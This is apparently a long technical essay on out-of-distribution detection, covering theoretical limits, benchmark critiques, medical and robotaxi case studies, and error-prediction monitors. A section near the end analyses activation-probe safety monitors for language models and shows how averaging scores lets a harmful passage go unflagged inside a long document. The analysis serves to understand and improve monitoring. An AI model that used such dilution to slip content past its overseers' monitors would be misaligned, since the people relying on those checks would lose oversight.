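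"Changes gradually" means that the density f satisfies |f(x) − f(y)| ≤ C‖x − y‖^γ for known constants C and γ (Hölder continuity). If this holds for the outliers, their density is zero at every ordinary input and at most C r^γ within distance r of one. A detector can therefore accept small balls around its training examples without accepting many outliers, even with no gap between ordinary inputs and outliers. This partly answers the question about near-OOD inputs.

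If the support is convex, any point between two ordinary inputs is also ordinary, so the detector can accept everything inside the smallest convex shape that contains its training examples. But if nearly all the ordinary data lie on the edge of a disc, that shape is a polygon that touches the edge only at its corners. The detector then rejects nearly all the ordinary data. Requiring the ordinary data to have a density rules this out, because an edge has no area.

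Garov and Chaudhuri suggest that detectors may do well in practice because real data and benchmarks have favourable properties like these, and because they deal with average cases. They leave testing this idea to later work. Their theorems also require knowing the constants in advance, and one of these, τ, describes the outliers. The reserve's staff would have to know how different a raccoon dog is from every badger before they had seen a raccoon dog. The convexity assumption is doubtful because it would require the detector to accept a raccoon dog whose features lay halfway between a badger's and a fox's.

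### The wrong questions

These theorems take the input space as given, but most practical detectors work with a classifier's features or logits. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) argue that this is a basic mistake. Methods such as Mahalanobis distance measure whether an input's features are far from those of the training data, while methods such as the top probability measure whether the classifier is unsure which known label to give. Neither quantity is the probability that the input came from a different distribution, and Li and colleagues expect that no adjustment of the scores will fix this.

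They divide the failures of feature-based detectors into two kinds. Features are indistinguishable when they have the same values for outliers and ordinary inputs, usually because the classifier could do its task without learning the difference. Features are irrelevant when they vary for reasons unrelated to the outliers and obscure the useful ones.

To measure the first kind, Li and colleagues trained an "oracle", a linear classifier, to separate ID features from OOD features using labelled examples of both. They tested it on held-out examples and treated the gap between its AUROC and 1 as error that no feature-based method could remove.

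In a small demonstration, they trained a network to classify CIFAR-10's aeroplanes, cats and trucks, which it did with 95% accuracy, and used dogs as outliers. The dogs' features almost entirely overlapped with the cats', since telling cats from vehicles doesn't require features that separate cats from dogs. Mahalanobis distance detected the dogs with an AUROC of 0.537.

Irrelevant features can make detection much worse even when one feature separates the groups well. For example, inputs might have 512 independent, normally distributed features, with outliers shifted by three standard deviations in only one. Scoring inputs by that feature's squared distance from the average gives an AUROC of 0.97. Adding up the squared distances over all 512 features lowers the AUROC to about 0.58, because the sum averages 512 for ordinary inputs and 521 for outliers, with a standard deviation of about 32.

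Li and colleagues tested this on four networks trained on ImageNet. They applied principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which data vary most, to ID and OOD features together, and kept the number of components that gave Mahalanobis distance its best AUROC. This raised AUROC by more than ten points on average. For the two Vision Transformers, it removed nearly all the error that the oracle could avoid.

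Which directions were useful depended on the outliers. The directions chosen for ImageNet-OOD made one of the transformers worse at detecting textures and iNaturalist plants. A developer with only ordinary data cannot know which directions to keep.

### How much the oracle test proves

The oracle's error shouldn't be called irreducible, because the oracle is linear and a nonlinear detector could make fewer errors. If ordinary inputs cluster around 0 and outliers lie equally often around −5 and 5, a linear classifier can do no better than guess, while distance from 0 separates the groups almost perfectly. *MOOD* (Yu, Pasarkar and Dieng, 2026) uses linear and nonlinear classifiers as similar probes, and points out that they measure only the information such a classifier can extract, not all the information in the features.

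An oracle's performance can also be inflated, because its ID and OOD examples come from different collections and it may separate them by incidental differences in how people made the images. *Dataset Identity, Not Novelty* (2026) addresses this problem by fitting detectors on some outlier collections and scoring them on another that was not used for fitting. Its title attributes an inflated gain in detection to the identity of the datasets. Some of the gap between Li and colleagues' oracle and ordinary detectors may likewise come from knowledge of particular collections that would not help on new ones.

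These objections apply less to the demonstration with dogs, because all the images come from CIFAR-10. But Li and colleagues picked a hard case to show that the failure can happen, so 0.537 is not an estimate of how well Mahalanobis distance usually performs.

### Uncertainty about labels

Logit-based detectors rely on a classifier being less confident about outliers than about ordinary inputs. Li and colleagues show exceptions among both. Classifiers are less confident about the many ImageNet photographs that fit more than one label, even though these are in-distribution. With only such photographs as the ordinary data and ImageNet-OOD as the outliers, AUROC was about 0.6. A small network trained to tell cars from trucks was as confident that dogs were trucks as it was about real trucks.

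They then tested 14 models on ImageNet-OOD, textures and iNaturalist plants. The detectors accepted most of the outliers, with an average FPR95 above 60% for each of four logit-based scores and 66.5% for the top probability.

Some of those acceptances were probably correct, because Bitterwolf and colleagues had found known ImageNet objects, including a zebra, in the texture images. Li and colleagues use the "striped" class as a prominent example of overconfidence. This objection is weaker for the plant images, few of which showed known objects, and for the manually curated ImageNet-OOD, on which the scores did worst.

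In their text experiments, BART, a language model trained to predict whether one sentence follows from another, accepted 95–96% of sentence pairs from SNLI, a collection derived from image captions. SNLI uses the same three labels as BART's training data, so accepting a pair is a mistake only if the model mislabels it. The model accepted 83–88% of pairs from QNLI, which was adapted from a question-answering dataset.

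The criticism also doesn't apply equally to all detectors. *One Model, Many Behaviors* (2026) tests whether 21 detectors, run on 56 models, succeed largely by separating outliers from correctly classified images. NNGuide and GRAM, two methods that make fuller use of the features, detected outliers almost equally well whether the classifier had labeled the ordinary images correctly or incorrectly.

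### A wrong density that detects better

A model of the ordinary data's density avoids the classifier altogether, but Li and colleagues argue that it too answers the wrong question. By Bayes' rule, the probability that x is an outlier rises with

p(x | OOD) / p(x | ID).

The density of the ordinary data gives only the denominator of the ratio of outlier density to ordinary density. Densities also depend on how developers record the data. If x is spread evenly between 0 and 1, every value has the same density. Recording x² instead gives the input x = 0.1 ten times the density of x = 1, although the inputs themselves are the same. The ratio doesn't change, because recording x² multiplies both densities at a given input by the same factor.

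Li and colleagues illustrate the point with ordinary inputs X from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, written N(0,1), and outliers Y from N(2,1). The true density of the ordinary data ranks inputs by their distance from 0, so AUROC is the chance that X² < Y². This happens when Y − X and Y + X have the same sign. Both have mean 2 and variance 2, and they are independent, so each is positive with probability

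p = Φ(2/√2) = Φ(√2) = 0.921,

where Φ is the cumulative probability of the standard normal distribution. AUROC is therefore

p² + (1 − p)² = 0.849 + 0.006 = 0.855.

If we replace the true density with that of N(μ,1) and move μ far to the left, the model fits the ordinary data worse and worse, but it now ranks inputs by how small they are. Its AUROC approaches the chance that X < Y, which is Φ(√2), or 0.921. No score can do better here, because the ratio in Bayes' rule increases steadily with x.

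The advantage depends on knowing which side the outliers are on, because the same scores would give very different results if the outliers came from N(−2,1) instead.

| Density used as the score | AUROC, outliers around 2 | AUROC, outliers around −2 |
|---|---|---|
| True density, μ = 0 | 0.855 | 0.855 |
| Wrong density, μ = −1 | 0.919 | 0.500 |
| Wrong density, μ → −∞ | 0.921 | 0.079 |

If the outliers are equally likely to be on either side of 0, ranking inputs by their distance from 0 is best, and the true density produces that ranking. The example proves that a better density model isn't always better at detecting particular outliers, but it gives someone who knows nothing about the outliers no reason to prefer the wrong model.

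The effect also appears in real features. Li and colleagues fitted a normal distribution to a ResNet's features for each ImageNet class, as the Mahalanobis distance method does. As they gradually replaced the estimated covariance matrix with one that treats all features alike, the fit to the ordinary data got worse, but detection of ImageNet-OOD images steadily improved.

Density can also capture differences that users don't care about. Li and colleagues note that if the training data contains 1,000 breeds of dog and ten of cat, a model that records each breed's frequency may treat any dog as 100 times more outlier-like than any cat. A useful model would ignore breed, but which details to ignore depends on what users want to flag.

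### Training on more data or on outliers

Li and colleagues also examine outlier exposure, one of the usual remedies. They trained a network on CIFAR-10, using 597 TinyImageNet classes as the sample outliers. This improved detection on most test sets of new classes, though not on MNIST digits. But it reduced the network's accuracy on shifted images of known classes by over 10%. These included blurred and noisy CIFAR-10 photographs and pictures of the same classes from other collections. The training had taught the network to give low-confidence predictions for unfamiliar images, including ones it could otherwise have labelled correctly.

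Adding an "unknown" class had similar limits. A network learned to recognise keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as examples of "unknown". It correctly rejected bottles and cans, which resemble cups, but did poorly at rejecting hamsters and mice, which are closer to porcupines.

Adding ordinary training data can make some detectors worse. Bayesian methods and ensembles rely on uncertainty about the model itself, which shrinks as data accumulate. In an experiment on three classes, Li and colleagues found that detection deteriorated as the training set grew. They trained only a linear final layer, whose parameters a large dataset can determine completely. Training a whole network leaves more room for variation, and D'Amour and colleagues' 50 ImageNet networks still varied widely on pixelated images after training on the full dataset. It is therefore uncertain how far Li and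 colleagues' result extends to ensembles of deep networks.

Li and colleagues recommend that developers first decide whether they want a system to handle a shift or to flag it. For shifts that leave the labels unchanged, such as images from a different hospital's scanner, they think good predictions are often more useful than warnings.

### Imperfect detectors can still reduce errors

A detector can be useful even if it doesn't measure exactly the right thing. If 2,000 of 100,000 woodland photographs are novel, a detector with an FPR95 of 60% flags 800 of them, along with 4,900 familiar ones. Staff who check all 5,700 flagged photographs find seven times as many novel ones as they would by checking the same number at random, but they miss the other 1,200.

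Yu and colleagues measured this kind of benefit in a much less favourable setting. They tested 15 detectors on networks that predict the properties of materials, with outliers such as nitrides or cubic crystals that were absent from the training data. The best detector's AUROC averaged 0.531. Refusing to predict for flagged materials still removed large errors somewhat more often than refusing at random. On a scale where random refusal scores 0 and refusing the worst predictions first scores 1, the detectors averaged between 0.14 and 0.37.

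The study also shows that novel inputs do not always lead to larger errors. In 111 of its 264 test settings, the network was at least as accurate on the outliers as on ordinary materials. In the other settings, detectors that use distance or density tended to do better as the difference in error grew. *MOOD* measures this difference with labelled outliers, so users cannot use the difference to predict whether a detector will work.

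*Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) criticises researchers who treat in-distribution inputs as safe and out-of-distribution inputs as unsafe. It argues for judging the safety of the whole system instead of relying on a detector's recall or accuracy. For language models, *Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs* (2026) reports that a small safety monitor combined with out-of-distribution detection outperformed a monitor 20 times its size.

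Another option is to predict the model's mistakes directly. *Knowledge-Guided Failure Prediction* (Zimmermann, Holzbach and Lerch, 2026) describes a monitor for systems that locate people in images. It compares the system's internal features with those of a large pretrained image model and treats a mismatch as a sign that the system has missed someone. At a false-positive rate of 5%, the share of people found in the accepted images rose from 64.3% to 84.5%. The monitor did much better than OOD detectors, including on drawings and other unusual kinds of image, but it protects only against the type of failure its designers chose.

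### Larger pretrained networks

Li and colleagues accept that pretraining on many classes generally improves detection. On ImageNet-OOD, FPR95 for the largest-logit score fell from 80.4% with a ResNet-50 to 44.8% with a version of DINOv2, the largest network they tested. But they object that the improvement is slow. Even with that network, the oracle's error on ImageNet-OOD was over 5%, and the best detector did much worse than the oracle.

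Some of the largest gains may also have occurred because the network had already learned the supposed novelties during pretraining. Li and colleagues saw a jump in AUROC on ImageNet-OOD for networks pretrained on ImageNet-21k, the source of ImageNet-OOD's images. The same may be true of Fort and colleagues' results on CIFAR.

Later tests suggest that pretraining helps more with unfamiliar domains than with new things inside a familiar one. *Beyond the Class Subspace* (2026) studies classifiers trained on a single domain and uses a second network, a teacher, to guide their training. With a ResNet-50 and Mahalanobis distance, this guidance cut the average FPR95 on images from other domains from 25.6% to 13.9%. Using the teacher alone as the detector gave an FPR95 of 1.1% on those images but 81.2% on novel images from within the domain, a problem the paper calls "largely unsolved".

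*Fi-ImageNet-1k* (2026) takes its outliers from ImageNet's own validation set, so they come from the same source as the in-distribution images. With thresholds set to accept 95% of in-distribution images, every supervised configuration it tested also accepted most of the outliers. The networks included DINOv3-7B, a successor to DINOv2.

### Are real outliers so difficult?

The impossibility proofs allow the outliers to be whatever the algorithm handles worst, but real outliers, such as raccoon dogs, aren't selected to fool a detector. In the example with pictures A and B, someone who knew that outliers look like A in 90% of cases could rank B as more ID-like and achieve an average AUROC of 0.70. This approach requires some knowledge of the outliers, as in Dong and colleagues' average-case theory of domain adaptation.

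This reply is a stronger objection to the theorems than to Li and colleagues' experiments, which did not use outliers designed to defeat a particular algorithm. Their 14 models failed on standard test sets. Yu and colleagues did not use such outliers either, and their detectors failed on groupings that chemists would recognise.

Faulty benchmarks can nevertheless make detection look harder than it is. Balachandran (2026) found such a case by accident in *Decodable but Not Detectable*. The paper tested a detector that measures how a document classifier's features change when parts of the network are switched off. Its AUROC was 0.326, far worse than guessing. The supposed outliers were memos, but the classifier had trained on memos, and the detector's sample of ordinary documents also contained them. Removing memos from both the training data and the sample, then retraining, raised AUROC to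 0.911.

Balachandran describes this as complementary to Li and colleagues' criticism, which the rest of the paper largely supports. A check of 24 standard benchmark pairs raised a warning for only one, CIFAR-100 with CIFAR-10 as the outliers, and Balachandran attributes that warning to the pair's real difficulty rather than a leak. In 19 settings without the fault, a linear classifier trained on labelled outliers separated them from ordinary inputs with an AUROC of 0.87 to 1.00. None of the detectors trained only on ordinary data matched the classifier.

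## The record in use to 2026: hospitals, driverless cars and language-model services

Deployed systems encounter conditions that their developers did not plan for, and hospitals, investigators and companies have described some of these events in detail. In the cases below, nobody reports that an OOD detector of the kind tested in research alerted people to the problem.

### A sepsis alert in the pandemic

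Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection. Epic Systems, which makes hospital record software, supplies a model that scores inpatients' risk of sepsis and alerts staff when the score is high. The University of Michigan Hospital switched the alerts off in April 2020. In *The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence*, Finlayson, Subbaswamy and colleagues (2021) attribute the decision to spurious alerts caused by changes in the hospital's patients during the COVID-19 pandemic.

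They write that the shift "fundamentally altered the relationship between fevers and bacterial sepsis". A fever that had once pointed to a bacterial infection could now easily come from the new virus. This was a concept shift as well as a change in the mix of patients, so reweighting old records to match the new patients could not have fully corrected it. The first version of Epic's model was a regression with fixed coefficients, according to *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, so it could not adapt by itself.

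Wong, Cao and colleagues (2021), in *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals*, report that nurses complained of too many alerts and that the hospital then paused them, between three and four weeks after admitting its first COVID-19 patient. The hospital's committee for clinical AI made the decision. Neither paper credits an automatic shift detector with detecting the problem at Michigan.

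Wong and colleagues then counted alerts at 24 hospitals in four health systems, allowing at most one alert per patient per day.

| Weeks from the first COVID-19 case | Patients in hospital | Alerts per day | Share of patients with an alert |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 before | 10,159 | 953 | 9% |
| 0 | 9,830 | 921 | 9% |
| 1 after | 8,593 | 911 | 11% |
| 2 after | 6,861 | 1,042 | 15% |
| 3 after | 6,634 | 1,363 | 21% |
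| 5 after | 6,536 | 1,504 | 23% |

Part of the rise in the last column occurred because hospitals cancelled elective surgery, which left patients who were sicker on average. But if the number of alerts had stayed at 953 while the number of patients fell to 6,634, the share would have risen only to 14%. The rest of the increase came from a 43% rise in the number of alerts.

These counts support the nurses' complaint about the volume of alerts, but they do not show that the alerts were wrong. Wong and colleagues did not measure the model's accuracy, and Finlayson and colleagues' letter includes no count of false alerts. The two papers also share an author from Michigan, so they are not fully independent. Wong and colleagues add that even accurate alerts might have been unhelpful, since many hospitals' sepsis procedures assume a bacterial infection.

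A program that tracked the share of patients with an alert could also have given a warning. The share had stayed at 9% or 10% for eight weeks before the first cases, and it was 15% two weeks after them. Such a program needs no examples of the new disease, but it works only on groups of patients and cannot show whether the patients have become sicker or the model has become less accurate.

Finlayson and colleagues offer hospitals a checklist of possible shifts. Many are specific changes that a committee can watch for, such as a new scanner, a new system of diagnostic codes or a merger with a rural clinic. For new diseases and other unexpected events, they advise monitoring the model's performance and making it easy for clinicians to report concerns.

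*Detecting and Remediating Harmful Data Shifts* describes an automatic alternative that looks for changes in hospital data. Its developers chose their detector using artificial shifts, then applied it to real changes, including the pandemic. Two hospitals switched to a more sensitive blood test for troponin, a protein released by damaged heart muscle, without causing a data shift. The data did shift when another hospital changed how often it ordered two other tests.

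The troponin result is hard to interpret because Finlayson and colleagues list the same kind of upgrade as one that changes what a detectable level means. Perhaps the upgrade made no practical difference to the model at those hospitals. But a detector that compares only the inputs can also miss a change in their meaning, because the numbers may look much the same even when the right conclusion to draw from them has changed.

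Epic released a second version of the sepsis model in November 2022 and trains it on each hospital's own data. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* tested it on 227,091 hospital stays and found an AUROC between 0.82 and 0.92, but also many alerts, few of them correct. This combination is common when the condition is rare, as in the earlier base-rate example. Local training helps with differences between hospitals, but a disease that arrives after the model is trained would still be missing from its training data.

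### Photograph detectors on medical images

A hospital that wanted an automatic warning might pick a detector that does well on standard benchmarks. In *OpenMIBOOD*, Gutbrod, Rauber and colleagues (2025) tested whether this works by running 24 detectors, developed on everyday photographs, on three medical classifiers. One classifier identifies dividing cells in tissue slides, another names the instruments in videos of gallbladder surgery, and the third separates brain scans of people with Alzheimer's disease from those of people without cognitive decline.

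The near-OOD images included other types of cancer, other operations, and brains with strokes or tumours. ViM, in the table below, combines the energy score with a measure of how far an image's features deviate in directions along which the training data barely varies.

| Near-OOD AUROC (%) | Tissue slides | Surgery | Brain scans | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top probability | 55.9 | 50.2 | 53.5 | 53.2 |
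| Energy score | 56.9 | 40.2 | 49.4 | 48.8 |
| ASH | 56.0 | 40.2 | 76.5 | 57.6 |
| Nearest neighbours | 61.6 | 55.4 | 97.7 | 71.6 |
| Mahalanobis distance, one layer | 63.2 | 76.5 | 96.2 | 78.6 |
| ViM | 62.7 | 81.1 | 98.4 | 80.7 |
| Mahalanobis distance, several layers | 91.8 | 97.1 | 99.5 | 96.1 |

ASH scored best in the earlier selection of results from the full ImageNet test, but here it does little better than guessing on tissue slides and worse than guessing on surgical images. Mahalanobis distance, which did poorly on ImageNet, scores best here. Gutbrod and colleagues suggest that medical images vary less and fall into fewer classes, which may give the classifier more compact features. They leave the exact reasons to later research.

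Confidence was misleading on the surgical images. When the classifier labelled an instrument a "grasper", its average confidence was 79% in the kind of operation it was trained on, but 94% on robotic instruments from kidney operations on pigs. Detectors based on probabilities or logits averaged an AUROC of 34% on those images, so they usually ranked the robotic instruments as more familiar than the known ones.

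The best method scored 96.1%, but Gutbrod and colleagues set its layer weights using validation images from the same near-OOD collections that they used for testing, so they had tuned it for the kind of novelty it was tested on. They mark the results as potentially misleading for a different reason, which is that the method seems to react largely to equipment.

On the tissue slides, it separated the images almost perfectly when the species, scanner and laboratory all changed along with the cell type. It did far worse when only the cell type changed. A tumour type missing from the training data, photographed on the hospital's usual scanner, is surely among the cases where doctors would most want a warning.

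Smoke in the surgical videos was also hard to detect. The same method separated smoky frames from clear ones with an AUROC of only 65%. Smoke often drifts through parts of the picture without instruments, and Gutbrod and colleagues think a classifier trained to name instruments barely represents those parts.

Gutbrod and colleagues also disagree with OpenOOD v1.5's full-spectrum scoring, which counts flags on altered images of known classes as false alarms. They argue that medical training data are often too scarce for a model to handle images from a new scanner, so a hospital may want a warning even though the possible diagnoses are the same.

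### Unknown hazards under ISO 21448

ISO 21448, a 2022 standard, gives carmakers a formal procedure for situations they failed to anticipate. It covers hazards that arise when nothing in the vehicle has broken but its design can't handle the situation. Engineers sort driving scenarios by whether they are hazardous and whether the developers know about them. They analyse and test the known hazards directly. They look for unknown ones through road driving, varied simulation and reports from vehicles in use, and add any they find to the known list. The aim is to make the remaining risk acceptably small, because nobody can show that it is zero.

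Statistics can put an upper limit on the rate of hazards that nobody has identified. If a fleet drives a million miles without a certain kind of harm, the true rate of that harm is below about three per million miles, with 95% confidence. A related method, the Good–Turing estimate, uses the number of kinds of event seen exactly once to estimate the chance that the next event will be of a new kind. If 10,000 recorded incidents include 20 kinds that have each occurred once, that chance is about 20/10,000, or 0.2%.

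Both estimates depend on future driving resembling past driving. They can describe rare events in deployment while conditions stay the same, but they are not reliable for a new city or for a power cut across half of a city where the cars already operate.

### The Cruise collision

On October 2, 2023, a driverless taxi run by Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary, hit a pedestrian in San Francisco just after another car had knocked her into its path. The taxi then dragged her about 20 feet. Cruise hired the law firm Quinn Emanuel and the engineering consultancy Exponent to investigate. *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (Koopman, 2024) combines their reports into one timeline.

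| Seconds from the taxi's impact | Event |
|---|---|
| −4.8 | The predicted paths of the pedestrian and a Nissan in the next lane are consistent with a collision, but the software doesn't consider one |
| −2.9 | The Nissan hits the pedestrian |
| −2.0 | The taxi's software stops tracking her continuously |
| −0.78 | She enters the taxi's lane, about 21.5 feet ahead |
| −0.25 | The software orders braking and steering |
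| 0 | The taxi hits her at 18.6 mph |
| 1.78 | The taxi stops |
| 1.83 | It starts to pull over, with her underneath |
| 5.8 | Wheel slip triggers a gradual stop |
| 8.8 | The taxi comes to rest |

Cruise called the impact unavoidable, but Koopman cites Exponent's finding that the taxi could have avoided her completely by braking as soon as she entered its lane. The investigators agree that the software then misclassified the collision as a side impact, which it was programmed to handle by pulling over instead of staying put. They also agree that a map error contributed, because the taxi was already in the outermost lane.

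Cruise's engineers were familiar with pedestrians and collisions, but not with the sequence in which a person disappeared from view beside a moving car and reappeared in front of the taxi. According to Koopman, Cruise staff called the idea of tracking someone through such an event "unrealistic" and an "insane hypothetical".

Two general checks limited the harm, although neither identified a pedestrian. The taxi braked before the impact because its sensors detected something in the road ahead, and its designers had programmed it to treat an unidentified object as a possible person. Later, the taxi ended its pullover early because it detected a mismatch between its wheels' speed and its own motion. Without that check, it might have continued for up to 100 feet. Like a novelty detector, both checks are meant to work on inputs that the software can't identify, but they rely on physical measurements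 rather than a classifier's confidence.

Remote staff connected within five seconds of the impact and could see and hear what had happened. By then the taxi was already moving again, because its software had waited only a twentieth of a second and could proceed without their permission. Koopman argues that it should have required their permission. A camera showed the pedestrian's legs throughout, so the system had the necessary information but no rule connecting it to the decision to move.

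Exponent found no hardware or software fault. Koopman takes this as a reason to look beyond faults to inadequate design, the subject of ISO 21448. Cruise recalled 950 vehicles in November 2023. Its recall notice, published by the US road-safety regulator NHTSA, describes the danger more generally as a car pulling over when it should not after certain collisions, such as one with a pedestrian low on the ground. Cruise updated its software to deal with this previously unknown hazard.

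### The San Francisco power cut

On December 20, 2025, a power cut darkened traffic lights across San Francisco. Videos on social media showed driverless taxis from Waymo, Alphabet's self-driving company, stopped in the middle of streets with their hazard lights flashing, according to Bloomberg Government's *Waymos Froze, Blocked Traffic During San Francisco Power Outage* (2025).

According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), the company had designed its cars to treat dark traffic lights as four-way stops, but they sometimes request confirmation from remote staff. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark junctions that day, but so many requested confirmation at once that the requests backed up, and some of the delayed cars added to the congestion. Waymo then suspended the service and instructed its cars to park.

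The situation at each junction was familiar, but the combination across the city was not. Delays can build quickly in such conditions. Suppose 20 people answer the cars' requests and each answer takes a minute, so they can handle 1,200 an hour. On a normal day, with 200 requests an hour, no car waits long. At 1,500 an hour, the backlog grows by 300 every hour. After two hours, 600 cars are waiting, and a new request takes half an hour to reach the front.

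Any detector that refers unfamiliar inputs to a person can overwhelm a small staff, even when its flags are correct. The detector is tested on inputs one by one, but a change in the surroundings can make many inputs unfamiliar at once, producing more flags than the staff can handle.

The backlog may not be the whole explanation. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) reports that the power cut also disabled mobile phone networks, and warns that cars could lose contact with remote staff. Waymo's account mentions only the backlog, and omits the number of requests and the length of the delays. Stanford CIS, a law and technology centre, published an observation that some stranded taxis were blocking others. Clearing them might have required moving the cars in a particular order, which is hard for a system that handles each car independently.

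Waymo responded by giving its cars information about regional power cuts, so that they can cross dark junctions "more decisively". This should help in the next power cut, but less in other emergencies. That is why Koopman, quoted in Insurance Journal's *Waymo's San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025), said regulators should now demand proof that robotaxis can handle an earthquake.

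Cruise's taxi moved when it should have waited for a person, while many of Waymo's cars could probably have moved but waited for human help. Koopman suggests that earlier criticism of stranded robotaxis may have encouraged Cruise to make its cars pull over promptly. A fixed response to trouble, whether stopping or clearing the lane, is designed for some kinds of unusual situations and can be harmful in others, so detecting that something is unusual isn't enough to choose a safe action.

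### Monitors for language models

Providers of language-model services can run a separate classifier that checks requests or answers for harmful content. Some of these monitors read the text. Others, called activation probes, read the internal numbers that the language model computes as it processes the text. A simple probe turns the list of numbers h for each token (a word or part of a word) into a score,

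score = w · h + b,

where developers learn the weights w and the constant b from labelled examples. The probe is cheap to run because the language model has already computed h. But it is still a classifier trained on one body of data, so it has the weaknesses described in earlier sections. If all the harmful examples were in English and many of the harmless ones were not, language could become a shortcut.

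Length alone can cause a shift. Suppose developers train and test a monitor's probe on messages of about 100 tokens, and the monitor flags any message whose average score per token is above 0.3. A 50-token passage that it should flag scores 0.9 per token, and ordinary text scores 0.05. In a 100-token message, the passage brings the average to 0.475, and the monitor flags the message. In a 10,000-token document, the same passage gives an average of 0.054, and the monitor does not flag the document.

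Using the highest score instead of the average avoids this problem but makes false alarms more likely in longer texts. If each ordinary token has a 0.01% chance of exceeding the threshold, independently of the others, the monitor wrongly flags 1% of 100-token messages and 63% of 10,000-token documents. A false-alarm rate measured on short messages therefore does not apply to long ones, even when every token is familiar.

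One possible remedy is to run an OOD detector alongside a small monitor. *Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs* reports a good result for this combination on a benchmark, but that doesn't show how well it would perform on the requests a real service receives.

Providers are also less able than the Michigan nurses to notice a failure. Users who get a false alarm may complain, but often nobody has a reason to report a missed request. To measure misses, a provider would have to check a sample of the conversations that its monitor accepted. If one in 10,000 accepted conversations is a miss, checkers would have to read about 30,000 to have a 95% chance of finding at least one.

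### Predicting errors instead of novelty

A hospital or a carmaker mainly wants to avoid wrong decisions, whether or not the inputs are novel. Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022), in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, therefore argue that researchers should judge a monitor by how well it catches the model's errors. They define the scope of a model f as the set of inputs on which it is right,

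D_f = {x : f(x) = Ω(x)},

where Ω(x) is the correct answer. The monitor's task is to reject every input outside D_f. Unlike the training distribution, this set depends on the model, so a better classifier has a larger scope.

Brightened CIFAR-10 photographs illustrate the difference. One classifier's accuracy fell from 94% on the originals to 80%, 55% and 38% at three increasing levels of brightness. There is no obvious level at which the photographs become out-of-distribution. A detector that rejected every photograph at the first level would discard four correct answers for every error it prevented.

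Guérin and colleagues then asked how many of a classifier's errors a perfect OOD detector would catch. They simulated one by using the test sets' labels for which images are outliers, and tested it on 27 outlier sets and two network designs. When the outliers were new classes, the detector missed more than 7% of the classifier's errors in most cases, because the classifier also makes mistakes on ordinary images. For altered images and deliberate attacks, it missed more and also rejected many correct answers.

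In use, the share it misses could be much larger. If a share π of inputs belongs to new classes and the classifier errs on a share e of the familiar ones, a perfect detector of new classes catches

π / [π + (1 − π)e]

of all errors. With equal numbers of new and familiar images and e = 7.5%, this is 93%. But suppose that one woodland photograph in 1,000 shows a new species and the reserve's classifier gets 5% of the others wrong. The perfect detector then catches only 2% of the errors.

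Which monitor looks best also depends on whether the goal is to catch classification errors or outliers. Guérin and colleagues compared six monitors. One of them, Outside-the-Box, draws the smallest boxes that contain the training features and rejects inputs whose features fall outside them. It caught the largest share of classification errors but did not stand out in the same way at catching outliers.

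Because the goal was to catch the classifier's errors, Guérin and colleagues also tried building monitors without the training images that the classifier got wrong. Developers usually treat all training images as examples of safe inputs. One of the networks misclassified only 127 of its 50,000 training images, but a few unusual examples can greatly enlarge the boxes that Outside-the-Box uses to define safe inputs. Leaving out the misclassified images raised the average share of errors it caught from 75% to 77%. About 68% of its rejections were still real errors, although a paired test showed a slight decline in this share.

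Later researchers have adopted this view. *Can we Defend Against the Unknown* (2024) defines a good monitor as one that rejects wrong predictions and accepts right ones, whatever distribution the inputs come from. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (2026), which deals with aircraft that use cameras to land, widens a model's scope to include inputs on which it is acceptably accurate. An estimate of a runway's position is never exactly right, so engineers have to specify how large an error is acceptable.

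Farquhar and Gal (2022), in *What 'Out-of-distribution' Is and Is Not*, object to the vagueness of the term, not to detection as a goal. They warn that people may mistake progress in limited cases for progress on OOD data in general. They distinguish transformed, related, complement and synthetic distributions, and offer a template for stating which kind of shift a result covers. The distinction matters in OpenMIBOOD, where one method was nearly perfect at detecting a new scanner but much weaker at detecting a new type of cell.

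### The case for flagging novelty

Guérin and colleagues concede that a classifier is always wrong about an input whose true class is not among those it can predict, so correctly flagging such an input as novel also correctly flags an error. Their criticism is strongest for altered versions of known classes. Li and colleagues also object that, for these inputs, researchers have turned to detection instead of making models cope with natural shifts.

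Scoring a monitor on the errors it catches doesn't avoid the problem of unanticipated inputs either, because researchers have to choose test inputs with known correct answers. A monitor that catches 95% of the errors on daytime and night photographs may catch none on infrared ones. A model's scope is precisely defined, but nobody can compute it for inputs whose correct answers are unknown.

The sepsis alert suggests another reason to watch for unfamiliar inputs. According to Wong and colleagues, even a correct alert might have prompted a response designed for the wrong kind of infection. A monitor that checked only the model's predictions would not have flagged such an alert, but a warning that the patients had changed would have given doctors a reason to reconsider the whole procedure.

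An error predictor and a novelty detector can also do different jobs. Suppose checking a photograph takes a minute and an uncaught error creates 50 minutes of work for the reserve. Staff should check a photograph if its chance of being misclassified is above 1/50, or 2%. For daytime photographs, thousands of past checks may show that the error predictor's estimate of 1% is about right, so staff can leave them unchecked. The predictor may also give 1% for the first infrared photographs, but no past checks support that figure. The novelty detector's job is to identify inputs whose error estimates lack such evidence.

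Flags of this kind can be temporary. If staff check 150 randomly chosen infrared photographs and find no errors, they can be 95% confident that the true error rate is below about 2%, and they can stop checking. If they find many errors, they can keep checking or retrain the classifier. This works only if the detector flags the infrared photographs, which a high score on other outliers does not guarantee.
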